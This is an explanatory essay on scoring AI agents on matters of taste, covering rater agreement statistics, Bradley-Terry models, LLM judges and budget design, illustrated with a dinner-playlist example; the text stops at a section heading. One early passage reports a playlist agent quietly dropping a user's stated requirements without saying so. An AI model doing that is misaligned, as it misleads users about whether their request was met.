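# Evaluating AI agents on matters of taste, where no right answer exists

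## What a taste task is and what a score can stand for

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that does a job in several steps and uses other software along the way. Much of the work people give agents can be checked at the end, for example by seeing whether code runs or a sum is correct. A taste task, such as choosing songs, picking the better of two stories or ranking research proposals, has no such check. Competent people can disagree about whether the result is good without any of them being mistaken.

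Researchers who evaluate agents on taste tasks borrow from older fields, including aesthetics, the statistics of measurement, music research and voting theory. They need this help because it is unclear what a score measures when judges can disagree without any of them being wrong. People in the AI industry seldom address this question when they talk about taste. Nguyen (2026), in *Why We Like Things*, quotes Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, calling taste "a new core skill", and complains that the people who invoke it often fail to explain what it is.

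### A playlist for a late dinner

Suppose a host asks an agent for a 15-song playlist for a late dinner. The list has to include one song the host names and run no longer than an hour. Three experienced curators, people who choose and order music for an audience, hear the agent's list and two others without knowing who or what made each. One curator ranks the agent's list first, one second, and one last.

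Agents already do this work. Meta's personal agent, Muse, has been able to build and edit Spotify playlists through conversation since September 2026. For example, when the user's calendar shows a road trip, Muse builds a playlist for it and starts it at departure (Keverenge, 2026, *Spotify just gave Meta Muse the keys to your music*). Spotify also makes playlists from a written prompt and gives a one-line reason for each song. *Melo* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent on the Chinese streaming service NetEase Cloud Music that turns typed requests into complete playlists.

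The words "for a late dinner" make the dinner request a matter of taste. All three curators may have listened carefully and understood the request, yet one wants the room quiet and another wants it lively. They could still disagree even if both knew everything about the songs.

Much of the request, though, has a right answer. A short program can count the songs, add up the minutes and look for the named song, and a curator who overlooks its absence has made a mistake. Most taste tasks have parts like these, and a pleasant result can hide a failure on them. When a Melo user asked for "niche Icelandic post-punk", the first search found three songs. The agent then widened the search to the Nordic countries and alternative rock, found 42 candidates and returned 15 tracks. Melo strayed further from a request for slow 1960s rock in Mongolian by female singers. It returned twenty tracks of Mongolian-flavoured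 rock and dropped the requirements for decade, language, female singers and tempo without telling the user. Wang and colleagues checked by hand the sessions in which Melo had recovered from a failed search, and found that 77 percent kept the core of the request. A listener might enjoy any of these lists, but whether a singer is a woman is a matter of fact, and an evaluation that folds such facts into an overall impression loses information that could have been checked with certainty.

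Some researchers use "taste" for a skill that always has right answers. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean the ability to pick the better of two directions in a long software or research project before the consequences show. The paper takes 502 such choices from recorded runs in which the later work revealed which direction was better. After two human reviewers had seen those outcomes, 170 of their 172 clear preferences matched the recorded answer. Later events can test this kind of foresight, but they can't settle whether the dinner should have been quiet.

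### Four things a score could estimate

The number the agent should get for its split verdict depends on what the score is meant to measure. The psychologist Samuel Messick held that each interpretation of a score needs its own evidence, and *DesignTaste* (2026), a benchmark for AI-made visual design, cites this principle for its own scoring. The dinner list's score can be interpreted in at least four ways, which require different calculations.

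Perhaps the list has a quality that all three curators perceive imperfectly. Their disagreement is then error, and averaging reduces it. The ranks 1, 2 and 3 average to 2, which makes the list middling, with a standard error (roughly, how far such an average tends to stray from the true value) of about 0.6 of a rank. On a scale only two ranks long, that makes the estimate nearly worthless. Asking more curators would improve it. A hundred who disagreed as widely as these three would bring the standard error down to 0.1.

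A score could instead stand for the verdict of qualified judges, but the organisers must first decide who qualifies. If the curator who put the list last programmes nightclubs and has never chosen music for a meal, they may strike out her vote, which improves the list's average to 1.5. If all three curators qualify, the organisers need a rule for split panels. Most use majority vote, which has paradoxes of its own. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces TasteBench, a benchmark of design and craft judgment. At least three experts compare each pair of items, and the majority's choice becomes the gold label, the answer that counts as correct. The benchmark leaves out pairs on which fewer than 60 percent of the experts agree.

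Under that rule, the middle curator decides both comparisons in the dinner example, because one curator ranked the agent's list first and another ranked it last. The list beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. Both results exceed the 60 percent threshold, and they count as much as unanimous pairs when a model's accuracy is scored. Measured against these labels, the curator who ranked the list first and the curator who ranked it last each get one of the two comparisons right.

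Someone planning music for a crowd may care more about how verdicts vary across a population. The result is then a distribution in which a third of the judges rank the list first, a third second and a third last. The average would hide this split, because a list that everyone finds acceptable and ranks second also averages 2. A host with twelve guests might badly want to know which of the two she has. Someone also has to specify the population, since curators, subscribers and people who eat late are different groups, and three judges reveal little about any of them. Even if the three were a random sample, one first place out of three would fit a true share anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. More judges would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not reduce it.

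The score could instead estimate how much the host likes the list, since she asked for it. The curators' rankings would then be useful only to the extent that her taste resembles one of theirs. If she shares the taste of the curator who ranked the list first, it should rank first, and the other two curators' objections should not lower its score. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) takes this approach to judging stories. It adapts a model to each expert using a small number of examples labelled by that expert, rather than using a universal measure of creativity.

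How an evaluator should spend money on a hundred more judgments depends on what the score is meant to stand for. They would hire curators to estimate a hidden quality, screen those curators first to get a qualified verdict, sample ordinary listeners to measure the spread of opinion, or play the host a hundred playlists to learn the host's personal liking. An evaluator can accept that more than one of these things exists. People's stable preferences are partly common to them all (shared taste) and partly peculiar to each person (private taste), and the size of each part has to be estimated from data.

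### Hume's critics and faultless disagreement

Hume's 18th-century essay *Of the Standard of Taste* is the classic statement of the idea that qualified judges set the standard. Hume thinks it is partly right that all feelings about an object are equally valid, since a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. Yet nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton. Hume's explanation is that some people are better judges than others. In a story he retells from *Don Quixote*, two men taste wine from a cask. One detects a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have five qualities: strong sense, delicate sentiment (the power to notice such small ingredients), practice, wide comparison and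 freedom from prejudice.

Hume's account is circular if good art is what true critics endorse and true critics are the people who endorse good art. He replied that whether someone has the five marks of a true critic is a question of fact, open to argument and evidence. This partly answers the objection, because an organiser can test whether a curator hears the difference between two recordings of one song, or count the dinners she has programmed music for, without asking which playlist she prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* reports that recent commentators, following Peter Kivy, see a regress where earlier ones saw a circle. Somebody must still judge whether the curator's ear is delicate enough and whether she has compared the right things. A rule for choosing a panel therefore reflects some of the taste of whoever wrote it. The psychologist Teresa Amabile's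 consensual assessment technique, which *DesignTaste* cites as a model for judging creativity, keeps the criteria that are easiest to check, using judges who know the field and work independently.

Hume also accepted that some differences in taste would remain whoever sat on the panel. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable". Scholars dispute whether his true critics would ever disagree. If they would, he should have expected cases in which three good curators reach three different verdicts.

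Philosophers now call this faultless disagreement. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* defines it as a case where one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. A short argument seems to prove it impossible. One curator affirms that the agent's list is the best of the three, and the other denies it. The list either is the best or is not, so one of them believes something false. If believing something false is a mistake, that curator is at fault.

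The replies to this argument roughly correspond to the possible meanings of a score. One reply is that "best" only means "the one I prefer", in which case the curators do not contradict each other, and an evaluator who collects their verdicts is collecting personal preferences. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu, 2020) defends the view that in some of these cases one party believes something false, though both followed the norms for forming beliefs. That view would suit a score that stands for a hidden quality which careful judges can miss. Kölbel accepts a form of relativism to keep the disagreement both real and faultless. He also cautions that even if faultless disagreement is possible on a subject, not every dispute on that subject has to be faultless. A man who has forgotten what an actress looked like can be mistaken about which of two actresses is prettier, and a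 curator who skipped the last five songs can be mistaken about the playlist.

Ordinary people do not consistently separate matters of taste from matters of fact either. Kaiser and Rudin, in *Arguing with experts*, gave 84 speakers of American English short dialogues in which one person called a wine, a beer, a painting or a film tasty, boring or the like, and another person denied it. In some dialogues both speakers were experts, and in others an expert contradicted a layperson. Participants rated each dialogue on a six-point scale from 1 (one speaker is wrong) to 6 (both could be right). They then said, for each field, whether they thought expert opinions were more valid than other people's.

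In every field, most participants considered all opinions equally valid, though fewer did so for wine and art than for beer and films. Those who favoured experts saw more fault in disagreements about wine and art, with regression coefficients of 1.03 and 1.59 on the six-point scale. They also found more fault when an expert disagreed with a layperson about wine than when two experts disagreed. For art, it made no difference who was disagreeing, and they rated even disagreements between two experts as relatively faulty. Kaiser and Rudin found no clear effects for beer and films, and they did not test music. In an earlier study, they had found that people see less fault in a disagreement over blue cheese, which divides eaters, than in one over chocolate, which nearly everyone likes. These findings show people's opinions about who can be wrong, but don't establish who is. Because those opinions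 vary with the field, the item and the person judging, an evaluator who treats the curators' disagreement as error, or as taste, is making a choice that other sensible people would make differently.

### Ratings, comparisons and the models trained on them

A rating gives each item a number independently of the others. On TasteBench's scale from 0 to 1, competent but generic work falls between 0.4 and 0.6, and exemplary work starts at 0.85. Ratings can record that all three dinner lists were dreadful, which no ordering can. But a strict curator's 0.6 may mean the same as a generous curator's 0.8. A ranking avoids this problem by recording only the order of the items, not how far apart they are. In a pairwise comparison, the judge only picks the better of two items, and a ranking of three lists contains three such comparisons. Wu and colleagues make pairwise choice their main task because,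 they say, craft experts often settle close calls that way.

To turn a pile of comparisons into scores, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item one hidden score, s, and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

An item has a 50 percent chance of being chosen over another with the same score, 73 percent with a lead of 1, and 88 percent with a lead of 2. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. At those scores, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The agent's list won three of its six comparisons: two with the first curator, one with the second, and none with the third. The model therefore places the list exactly halfway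 between its two rivals, regardless of how the curators ranked those two.

If the agent's list is A and the three curators ranked the lists ABC, BAC and BCA, the fitted scores are about 1.15 for B, 0 for A and −1.15 for C, and the model gives a 76 percent chance that a curator prefers B to A. That figure could mean that all curators share one taste but apply it inconsistently, so that each would choose B about three times out of four, or that about three quarters of curators always choose B and the rest always choose A. The formula is the same in both cases, and a single verdict from each curator on each pair does little to distinguish them.

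AI developers widely use the same formula to train reward models, which learn from human preferences to score any output. Developers then use those scores to train or steer another model. In the usual method, they give the reward model pairs of outputs along with the choice a person made, and adjust it to reduce a penalty of −log P, where P is the Bradley-Terry chance that its scores gave to that choice. The penalty is 0.13 if that chance was 88 percent and 2.1 if it was 12 percent. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby made a related point to Nguyen, that language models already incorporate judgments of taste, including people's ratings of response quality.

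An LLM judge is a language model that an evaluator asks to grade or compare outputs in place of a person. It is cheap because it needs only written instructions, but it can be biased. Pan and colleagues note that swapping the order of two options changes many models' answers. They therefore ask every question in both orders and count it as correct only if both answers are right, which cuts the score for random guessing from 50 to 25 percent. *DesignTaste* cites earlier research on two other biases, towards long answers and towards a model's own writing. Swapping the order removes one source of error but doesn't settle whose taste the judge should match. A reward model fitted to the three curators' choices leaves the same question open, because it estimates whatever their pooled choices estimate.

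### What changes when an agent makes the list

The curators judged a set of songs, and scores for single songs do not add up to a score for the set. Fifteen songs that each deserve a place can still make a poor dinner playlist if two of them sound alike or the loudest one plays during coffee. The order also matters, and fifteen songs can be played in about 1.3 trillion different orders.

The set also results from a series of decisions. Melo first interprets the request, then plans its searches, runs them, checks the results and assembles the list. Someone who types "Africa" probably wants the song by the band Toto, but a language model may interpret it as the continent, and every later step can then be done well for the wrong request. Wang and colleagues built a test set with many hard requests. On the requests that named songs or artists, Melo misidentified what the user meant 17.4 percent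 of the time without safeguards and 9.6 percent with them. Curators who hear only the finished list might well attribute such a failure to bad taste. An evaluator can tell a misread request from a poor choice of songs by reading the transcript, which the AI developer Anthropic defines in its engineering guidance as the complete record of an attempt.

The agent would probably return a different list if asked again tomorrow. Wang and colleagues report that the same prompt and input give different outputs, and that the variation compounds from step to step, so they ran each test request three times. Anthropic calls each attempt a trial and runs several for the same reason. The three curators' rankings of the dinner list (first, second and last) come from a single trial. Suppose the agent made five lists from the same request and all three curators ranked each one against the two rivals. If one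 curator always ranked the agent first and another always ranked it last, the disagreement would be between the curators, and averaging would not remove it. If the agent's rank changed from list to list, the cause could be variation in the agent's output or inconsistency in the curators' judgments. To separate the two, the curators would have to hear one of the lists again without recognising it.

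## The statistics of agreement between raters

Separating differences in taste from inconsistent judging requires two measurements. Inter-rater agreement is how closely different people's judgments of the same item match, and intra-rater agreement is how closely one person's judgments match when they judge the same item again later. Most of the common statistics measure only inter-rater agreement.

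### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two curators go through 100 tracks and accept or reject each one for a dinner playlist. They both accept 40, both reject 30, and split on the other 30, with each accepting 15 that the other rejects. They agree on 70 percent of the tracks, which is less impressive than it sounds because two people tossing coins would agree on about 50 percent.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

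κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement the two curators would reach by chance if each kept the same acceptance rate but ignored the music. The numerator is the amount by which their agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Each curator accepted 55 tracks, so by chance they would both accept a track 0.55 × 0.55 of the time and both reject one 0.45 × 0.45 of the time. Pe is the sum of these, 0.505, and kappa is 0.195 / 0.495, or about 0.39.

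Now suppose both curators accept 68 tracks, both reject 2, and they disagree on the other 30, with each again accepting half of those. They still agree on 70 percent, but each curator now accepts 83 tracks. Chance agreement rises to 0.83² + 0.17², or 0.718, and kappa falls to about −0.06. Nearly all their agreement is on acceptances, which would mostly coincide by chance. They agree on rejections slightly less often than chance would predict, since the second curator rejects 17 percent of all the tracks but only 12 percent (2 of 17) of those the first rejected.

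*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives a more extreme case, in which two raters agree on 90 of 100 items and kappa is −0.05. It also describes a second paradox, that kappa can rise when the raters differ more in how often they answer yes. In two of its tables, the raters agree on 60 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater answers yes 60 times and the other 70 times, but 0.26 when the counts are 60 and 30, because the second pair would agree less often by chance.

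Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer a measure called the B-statistic, which depends less on how common each verdict is. It gives about 0.50 for the first pair of curators and 0.64 for the second, whereas kappa is higher for the first pair. For choosing songs, kappa's lower score for the second pair is probably more useful. If nearly every track in the pool is acceptable, two curators can agree on most of them and still be no help in finding the few that would spoil the dinner. It is simplest to report agreement on each verdict separately, which no single coefficient does. By the usual formula, the second pair's agreement is 82 percent on acceptances and 12 percent on rejections.

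### Larger panels and other scales

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Fleiss's kappa extends it to any fixed number of raters by calculating, for each item, the share of pairs of raters who agree. When a panel of three splits two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so a majority verdict counts as one-third agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement rather than agreement. It equals 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated even when some raters have skipped some items, and the researcher can choose how much each disagreement counts. On a five-point scale, for example, a 1 against a 5 can count sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Alpha has the same problem with lopsided verdicts as kappa, though. For the two pairs of curators, alpha is 0.40 and −0.06, almost the same as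 kappa.

For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items. James's (2026) guide to agreement measures, *Counting on Consensus*, lists six versions, which can give different results. If one curator rates five songs 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and a stricter one rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a version that measures consistency gives a perfect 1. A version that measures absolute agreement gives 0.83, because it counts the constant gap as disagreement. That gap matters to an organiser who rejects every song rated below 3, but not to one who only needs to know which song is best.

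Papers often translate a coefficient into a word. The usual scale, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, calls anything below 0 poor, 0.21 to 0.40 fair and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) still uses it, describing a kappa of 0.737 between two annotators as substantial and their labels as a reliable ground truth. On this scale the first pair of curators has fair agreement and the second has poor agreement, although both pairs agree on 70 tracks. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a real example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, nearly always on the same verdict, and kappa was 0.18. The paper then rebalances the data so that the two verdicts are about equally common. The number of agreements stays the same, but kappa rises to 0.77, which would change the label from slight to substantial.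 James notes that researchers have never universally accepted such thresholds.

A high coefficient means little if the raters reached it by following an odd rule. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how researchers wrote detailed instructions for classifying violence on television. Their coders agreed well, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. Raters who followed equally strict rules for a dinner playlist, based on, say, tempo and loudness, could also agree closely without judging whether the music suited the dinner.

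### Splitting a rating into its parts

A coefficient reports how much raters disagree, but not why. To find out why, researchers treat each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item + rater severity + item-by-rater + error

The item part is shared taste, or how much people in general like the song compared with the average song. Rater severity is how high or low a particular person rates everything. The item-by-rater part is private taste, or that person's particular liking or dislike for that song. The error is whatever would change if they rated it again. Researchers estimate how much each part varies and call the results variance components.

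The severity part is ambiguous. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* notes that a person who gives low ratings may find everything less attractive or may use the scale differently, so it infers private taste only from the item-by-rater part. Rankings and pairwise comparisons leave out severity.

Private taste is harder to separate from error. Suppose ratings average 5 out of 10, a song usually scores one point above average, and a strict curator usually rates one point below. Her expected rating for the song is 5, but she gives it an 8. She may have added the extra 3 points because she loves the song, because she was in a good mood, or because she pressed the wrong key. We can't tell from one rating how much of the difference is taste and how much is error. Adding more curators or songs doesn't help, because each new rating includes its own unknown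 amounts of both.

A second rating of the same song by the same curator does help. If she gives it another 8 a month later, without remembering the first, private taste becomes the better explanation. If she gives it a 5, the first rating was probably error. Over many songs, the ratings of two different curators have only the item part in common, while one curator's two sets of ratings have both the item part and her private taste in common. With severity set aside and ratings equally spread out, this gives a simple rule:

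private taste = correlation between a rater's two sessions − correlation between different raters

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports how closely people's ratings of photographs matched their own repeat ratings and other people's ratings. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, which implies that about 37 percent of the variance was shared, 25 percent was private and 38 percent was error. When the same people rated unfamiliar faces on gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, so little of the variance was private. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* uses the same design for artworks, with two sessions and a separate component for the session, so that a general change in everyone's ratings is not counted as error.

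Repeated ratings don't always separate taste from error. Raters who remember their first answers look more consistent than they are, and a real change of taste between sessions looks like error. A mistake that a rater repeats looks like private taste. A curator who thinks "late dinner" means an after-party will probably still think so next month, so her repeated ratings will show a strong, consistent preference for dance music. Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot study first to see which disagreements go away once the instructions are clearer. Organisers have given wine and music juries the same items twice, but many AI benchmarks collect only one judgment per person, so they can't separate taste from error at all.

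Unless curators rate the same items more than once, their agreement with one another can't show whether an agent should learn each curator's taste. If different curators' ratings correlate at 0.40, the other 60 percent of the variance could be entirely error, in which case each curator's repeat ratings would also correlate at only 0.40 and an agent would have no personal taste to learn. It could equally be entirely personal taste, in which case each curator would repeat her ratings exactly and an agent that gave everyone the average favourite would miss most of what she likes.

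### What averaging does

Averaging the ratings of several people keeps the item part whole and shrinks everything else. If one rater's reliability is r, meaning that a share r of the variance comes from the items, then averaging k raters divides the remaining 1 − r by k. The reliability of the average is r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which psychologists usually write as the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of k raters = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

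If the average correlation between pairs of raters (r) is 0.40, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average score of three raters a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67, and the average score of ten raters a reliability of 4 / 4.6, or about 0.87. Going from one rater to three adds about 0.27, more than the 0.20 added by going from three to ten.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers often use averaged ratings but report the reliability of a single rater, which understates how reliable the data are. In a well-known set of 353 word pairs, each rated for similarity 13 times, a single rating has a reliability of 0.59, while the average of 13 has a reliability of 0.95. They had new raters repeat the exercise twice, and the two sets of averages agreed at 0.94, close to the theoretical prediction. They suggest reporting both figures, because the single-rater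 figure describes the raters and the averaged figure describes the data people use.

For taste tasks, the higher figure can also mislead, because the formula treats private taste as noise to average away and so gives the reliability of a population's opinion. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports beauty ratings for a large set of images. Two people's ratings correlated at only 0.40 on average, yet when the researchers split the raters into random halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976. The average was very stable but still a poor guide to any one person's taste.

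### Two human ceilings

The human ceiling is the best score a system could expect against human labels, given how much the labels disagree. It is higher than the level at which humans agree with one another, though people often treat the two as the same.

Suppose one rater's scores are scaled to have a variance of 1, and 0.40 of that variance comes from the items. A perfect predictor of the average opinion outputs exactly the item part of each score. Its covariance with the rater's scores is 0.40, because the rest of each score is unrelated to the item part. Dividing by the two standard deviations, √0.40 and 1, gives a correlation of √0.40, or about 0.63. A second human rater's scores also contain private taste and error, so they correlate with the first rater's at only 0.40. A system that predicts only the average opinion can therefore agree with a person much better than another person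 does.

The ceiling on a system's correlation with the labels is the square root of the labels' reliability, so it rises to about 0.82 when the labels average three raters and 0.93 when they average ten. It also rises if the system can learn an individual's taste. If a curator's repeated ratings of the same items correlate at 0.70, the ceiling is √0.70, or 0.84, for a system that knows her stable taste and 0.63 for one that knows only the average taste.

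This can help explain results that might otherwise look like superhuman judgment. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with human coders on 14 studies. In the seven studies where humans agreed least, agreement among the humans averaged 0.28, while every model except the oldest agreed with the humans at 0.29 to 0.44. These figures are not simple correlations, so the square root does not apply exactly, but models that had only learned the common opinion could produce the same pattern.

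The derivation assumes that the raters judge independently and that the system is meant to predict the opinion of the same population. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows what can happen when these assumptions don't hold. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 machine-written summaries. Both panels' average ratings were reliable (0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd on coherence), which puts both ceilings at around 0.9. The best LLM judge correlated with the experts at 0.55 on average and with the crowd at 0.04. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better, so the low correlation with the crowd was not simply due to a weak judge. The expert ratings varied with the system that had written the summary, while the crowd's varied with the news article it came from. Narayanan does not identify the cause. The rating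 procedures also differed. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores before the second, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that rise may come from experts deferring to colleagues, which inflates both reliability and the ceiling.

When the data are votes, the ceiling is the highest accuracy a system can reach in predicting them. Suppose people choose between two playlists, and a system guesses the choice of one random voter. If 60 percent prefer A, the system does best by always guessing A, which is right 60 percent of the time. Over many pairs, the ceiling is therefore the average of the larger vote shares. For three pairs that split 50–50, 60–40 and 90–10, it is 67 percent. Two random voters would agree even less often, about 61 percent of the time.

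In practice nobody knows the true vote shares, and small panels make them look more lopsided than they are. Three voters can never split evenly, so even a pair with a true 50–50 split shows a majority of at least two thirds. An evaluator who estimated the ceiling for these three pairs from three votes on each would get about 81 percent on average, and might then fault the system for falling short of a ceiling that was set too high.

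Using the majority verdict as the gold label also raises the ceiling. With three voters per pair, the majority would favor the less popular playlist in the 60–40 pair about 35 percent of the time, and the best possible accuracy over all three pairs would be about 71 percent. Dropping contested pairs, as TasteBench does, raises the ceiling too. Without the 50–50 pair, the ceiling against single votes is 75 percent. Two benchmarks with different rules for contested items can therefore give the same system quite different accuracies.

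### Sampling briefs, raters and runs

An agent's score depends on the raters, the briefs (the written requests, such as the one for a late dinner) and the agent's runs. The evaluator chose the briefs from many possible ones and recorded only one or a few of the possible runs. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends the variance components to several such samples at once. Evaluators can use it to estimate how much a score would change with new raters, briefs and runs.

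*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through a simulated example in which three LLM judges each rate 120 short texts by language learners, with four wordings of the same instructions and five runs per wording. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agree closely, at about 0.93. But the ranking of the texts also changes with the model and, to a lesser degree, with the wording. Counting both kinds of variation as error lowers the reliability of a single rating to 0.74. Five runs of the same set-up raise it only to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88.

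Human raters fit the same framework. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats both the writing tasks and the raters, human or AI, as samples from larger sets. To compare agents, let the same raters hear every agent's output for every brief. The error in an agent's average score then has five parts:

- agent-by-brief variance ÷ briefs
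- agent-by-rater variance ÷ raters
- agent-by-brief-by-rater variance ÷ (briefs × raters)
- run variance ÷ (briefs × runs per brief)
- leftover variance ÷ (briefs × raters × runs per brief)

The first part is included because an agent may be good at dinners and bad at road trips, and the second because a rater may like one agent's style in general. The generalizability coefficient is the real variance between agents divided by the sum of that variance and the error. In a hypothetical example, the variance between agents is 0.10 and the other components, in the order listed, are 0.20, 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.60.

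| Design | Judgments per agent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 briefs, 3 raters, 1 run | 30 | 0.55 |
| 10 briefs, 3 raters, 5 runs | 150 | 0.67 |
| 10 briefs, 15 raters, 1 run | 150 | 0.67 |
| 50 briefs, 3 raters, 1 run | 150 | 0.77 |

Adding briefs works better here because each new brief comes with a new run, which averages out variation both between briefs and between runs. But more than half of the error left in the last design comes from the three raters' individual preferences for particular agents, which adding more briefs would not reduce.

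An evaluator can also decide that these three raters are the only ones who matter, perhaps because they run the radio station that will use the agent. Their leanings then count as part of what the score measures, and the last coefficient rises from 0.77 to 0.90 with no new judgments. The claim is now narrower because it covers only what these three people prefer. Kishore makes the same point about a fixed set of models and asks researchers to state which claim they are making.

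A high coefficient does not show that the raters are judging the right thing. Kishore made the simulated models favor longer answers more than the simulated humans did. The models' combined score still correlated with the average human rating at 0.88 and met the usual standards for agreement. The bias appeared only in a separate test of whether the gap between the models' and the humans' scores grew with length.

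### Dividing a budget between items and raters

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have studied the trade-off between rating more items and using more raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a post on Google's research blog, Korn and Welty (2026) compare this to judging a restaurant, where a thousand people can each try one meal or twenty people can all try the same fifty. They conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that evaluators often need more than ten.

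The paper behind the post makes a more qualified claim. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated a pool of people and two machines, with answer patterns fitted to real datasets. Machine A answers as the people do, and machine B does the same with some added noise, so a good evaluation should find A better. The researchers looked for the smallest total number of judgments at which a statistical test would detect the difference, and for the best number of raters per item given that total. The five datasets cover toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations (DICES), offensiveness as judged by people in 21 countries (D3code) and two questions about job-related tweets. None involves aesthetic taste, though raters disagree in all of them.

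The answer depended heavily on the measure. Accuracy is how often the machine's most common answer matches the people's. Total variation compares the full spread of answers. If people split 60–40 and the machine splits 90–10, the distance is 0.30. The results below are for a moderate disturbance.

| Dataset | Accuracy: judgments (raters per item) | Total variation: judgments (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
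| Toxicity | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3code | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five datasets. The exception was a question with twelve possible answers. Pandita and colleagues explain that extra votes make the majority answer more stable for both machines, so the worse one catches up. The extra votes also use money that could have bought more items. Detecting the difference with total variation took dozens or hundreds of raters per item, but on every dataset it took no more judgments in total than accuracy did. In the dinner example, the organiser should buy more briefs to measure how often an agent matches the majority, or more listeners per brief to measure how opinion divides.

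The large numbers of raters per item call for some caution. A thousand judgments at 140 per item cover only seven items, and 250 at 240 per item cover one. Such a design may detect a disturbance that the simulator spreads evenly over all items, but seven briefs are too few to represent everything people ask a playlist agent for. The recommended number of raters also depends on how reliability is defined. For total variation, the narrowest confidence intervals came from one to eight raters per item, far fewer than the best statistical tests needed. Pandita and colleagues tried only one kind of disturbance and did not check their results against new data, which they say their laboratory could not afford to collect.

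Other studies support rating more items rather than collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) finds that rating a set of documents once gives more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which tries to predict how a whole panel will label each item, finds that spreading labels evenly beat concentrating them on fewer items at all 15 simulated budgets, and by a significant margin at 14. The first result fits the Google finding for accuracy, since a ranking of systems depends on averages over many items. The second is harder to reconcile with Google's results because it concerns the spread of opinion, and the paper limits its advice to the datasets and procedures it used.

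*Forest vs Tree* also treats every judgment as if it came from a different person, but in practice the same people rate many items and bring the same leanings to each. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by resampling real raters along with all their ratings, which generally raised the number of judgments required. For toxic comments, which the original raters had judged in batches of 20, accuracy needed 2,500 judgments instead of 500. An organiser who hires the same three curators for every brief should expect a similar increase, because a hundred verdicts from three people contain less information about taste in general than one verdict each from a hundred people.

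## Experts asked to judge the same thing twice

Organisers rarely ask experts to judge the same item twice, so there is little direct evidence of their consistency. Some comes from *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008), which analyses a test run from 2005 to 2008 with 65 to 70 expert judges a year. Each panel of four tasted a flight of 30 wines that included, without the judges' knowledge, sets of three glasses from the same bottle.

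About 10 percent of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10 percent sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. A judge's taste is unlikely to change that much within a flight, so nearly all of this variation must be error.

Counting medals exaggerates the error somewhat. If a judge thinks a wine is exactly on the line between silver and gold, tiny changes in her score will move it from one medal to the other, and three glasses of it will all get the same medal only a quarter of the time. Luck can also make a judge look consistent. A judge who picked at random among gold, silver, bronze and no medal would give three glasses the same result one time in 16. An organiser who wants to keep only the consistent judges should therefore test them more than once.

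Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than wines they liked. But the test can't show how much of the disagreement between judges came from private taste, because the judges tasted most of the wines only once.

### The order of play at a piano competition

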